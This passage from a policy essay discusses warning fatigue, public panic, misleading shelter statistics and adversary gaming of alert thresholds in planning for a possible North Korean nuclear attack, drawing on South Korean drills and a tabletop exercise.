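People may stop responding to warnings after several false alarms. Roulston and Smith's weather model showed how damaging this could be, but it assumed that people respond this way and did not measure whether they do. In South Korea, some people were sceptical even before they had heard many warnings. When the country held its first civil defence drill in six years, one person told reporters that North Korea's actions seemed more like warnings than a direct threat, and wondered whether the training would resemble a real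 war. Asia News Network's *As South Korea holds first civil defence drill after 6 years* also quotes Leif-Eric Easley, a professor in Seoul, who said that drills let national and local authorities practise their logistics and communications. Authorities can get this practice even if the public doesn't feel threatened.

The table reduces public fatigue by not involving ordinary people until the forecast is above 25%. Officials could still tire of fortnightly checks that prove unnecessary, so the staff should count these checks. If the second row applied for ten months of the year, it would be sensible to raise the threshold or make the checks routine. An annual drill avoids this fatigue because nobody claims that an attack is coming that day.

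Warnings can also cause panic, as a mistaken evacuation alert from the authorities in Seoul did in May 2023. Bremer reports in *Map apps add locations where South Koreans can shelter* that people could later search for shelters on navigation apps. People who already know where to go have one less reason to panic, even when an alert is false.

In AFCEA's *Indo-Pacific Experts*, Lauren Gilbert, who worked on Guardian Tiger III, says many people hear the word "nuclear" and think the world is over, and that their panic then puts pressure on leaders. She and her colleagues recommend explaining the effects of small nuclear weapons in advance. This seems sensible, although their view that informed people would stay calmer is mainly expert judgement. A booklet about nuclear attack could itself worry readers if it arrived during a crisis, so it should go out in a quiet month, perhaps as part of general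 advice on earthquakes and fires.

South Korea's 2026 drill is mildly encouraging. The allies cut back the military side of the exercise at Donald Trump's request, but South Korea still held the civil defence drill. President Lee said its purpose was to protect people and preserve daily life, not to prepare for war, according to Africanews' *Sirens, shelters and scaled-back war games* (2026). A government can therefore practise sheltering while reducing the manoeuvres that North Korea is more likely to find threatening.

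Plans can also reassure people too much. Nakagawa (2026), writing for the Japanese investigative site Tansa, criticises the evacuation plan of Kumamoto, a city that hosts missiles. The city's underground shelters have room for only 5.7% of residents, and a city employee told the reporter, "we are not experts". A resident who heard only that Japan has shelter space for more than its whole population would be badly misled. Governments could avoid much of this false reassurance by publishing what each shelter protects against and for how long. Switzerland already counts only underground facilities as emergency shelters.

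Preparations may falsely reassure leaders too. A president who believes that bases and cities can withstand a small nuclear attack might take more risks with North Korea. This worry has no complete answer, but a lack of preparation doesn't guarantee caution either. The players in Guardian Tiger III gave little thought to protecting anyone and still escalated to an all-out attack on the regime. Any list of protective measures should include an estimate of how many people would die even if every measure worked.

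### An adversary who knows the triggers

If Kim knew the thresholds, he might stage alarming movements every few weeks to make the Americans pay for repeated preparations, or keep his forces just quiet enough to stay below the next threshold. He could also try to manipulate the news that the AI systems use.

Garlauskas and colleagues faced a similar problem when they defined a limited nuclear attack. They warned against a strict definition in military doctrine because it could limit leaders' choices in a crisis. Yet the analysts who observed their exercise thought agreed criteria would have helped the American team, which had wasted time arguing over what counted as one. Both points are reasonable, because fixed rules save time under pressure but are easier to exploit and cannot anticipate every attack.

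The table therefore sets strict rules for small steps and leaves more discretion for large ones. The second row can be almost automatic, since a bluff would take up only some US staff time and a few phone calls. In the third and fourth rows, reaching the threshold only allows officials to consider the measures. They still need evidence from outside the news, and they can decline to act if they suspect that North Korea is bluffing.

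The government could keep the exact thresholds secret and change them from time to time, while telling the allies and a few members of Congress what they are. But the public then couldn't judge whether the plan was sensible, and the thresholds could still leak. Officials should also be free to depart from the table if they record their reasons at the time. Their staff could review those reasons in the next calm month and decide whether the officials or the thresholds had been wrong.
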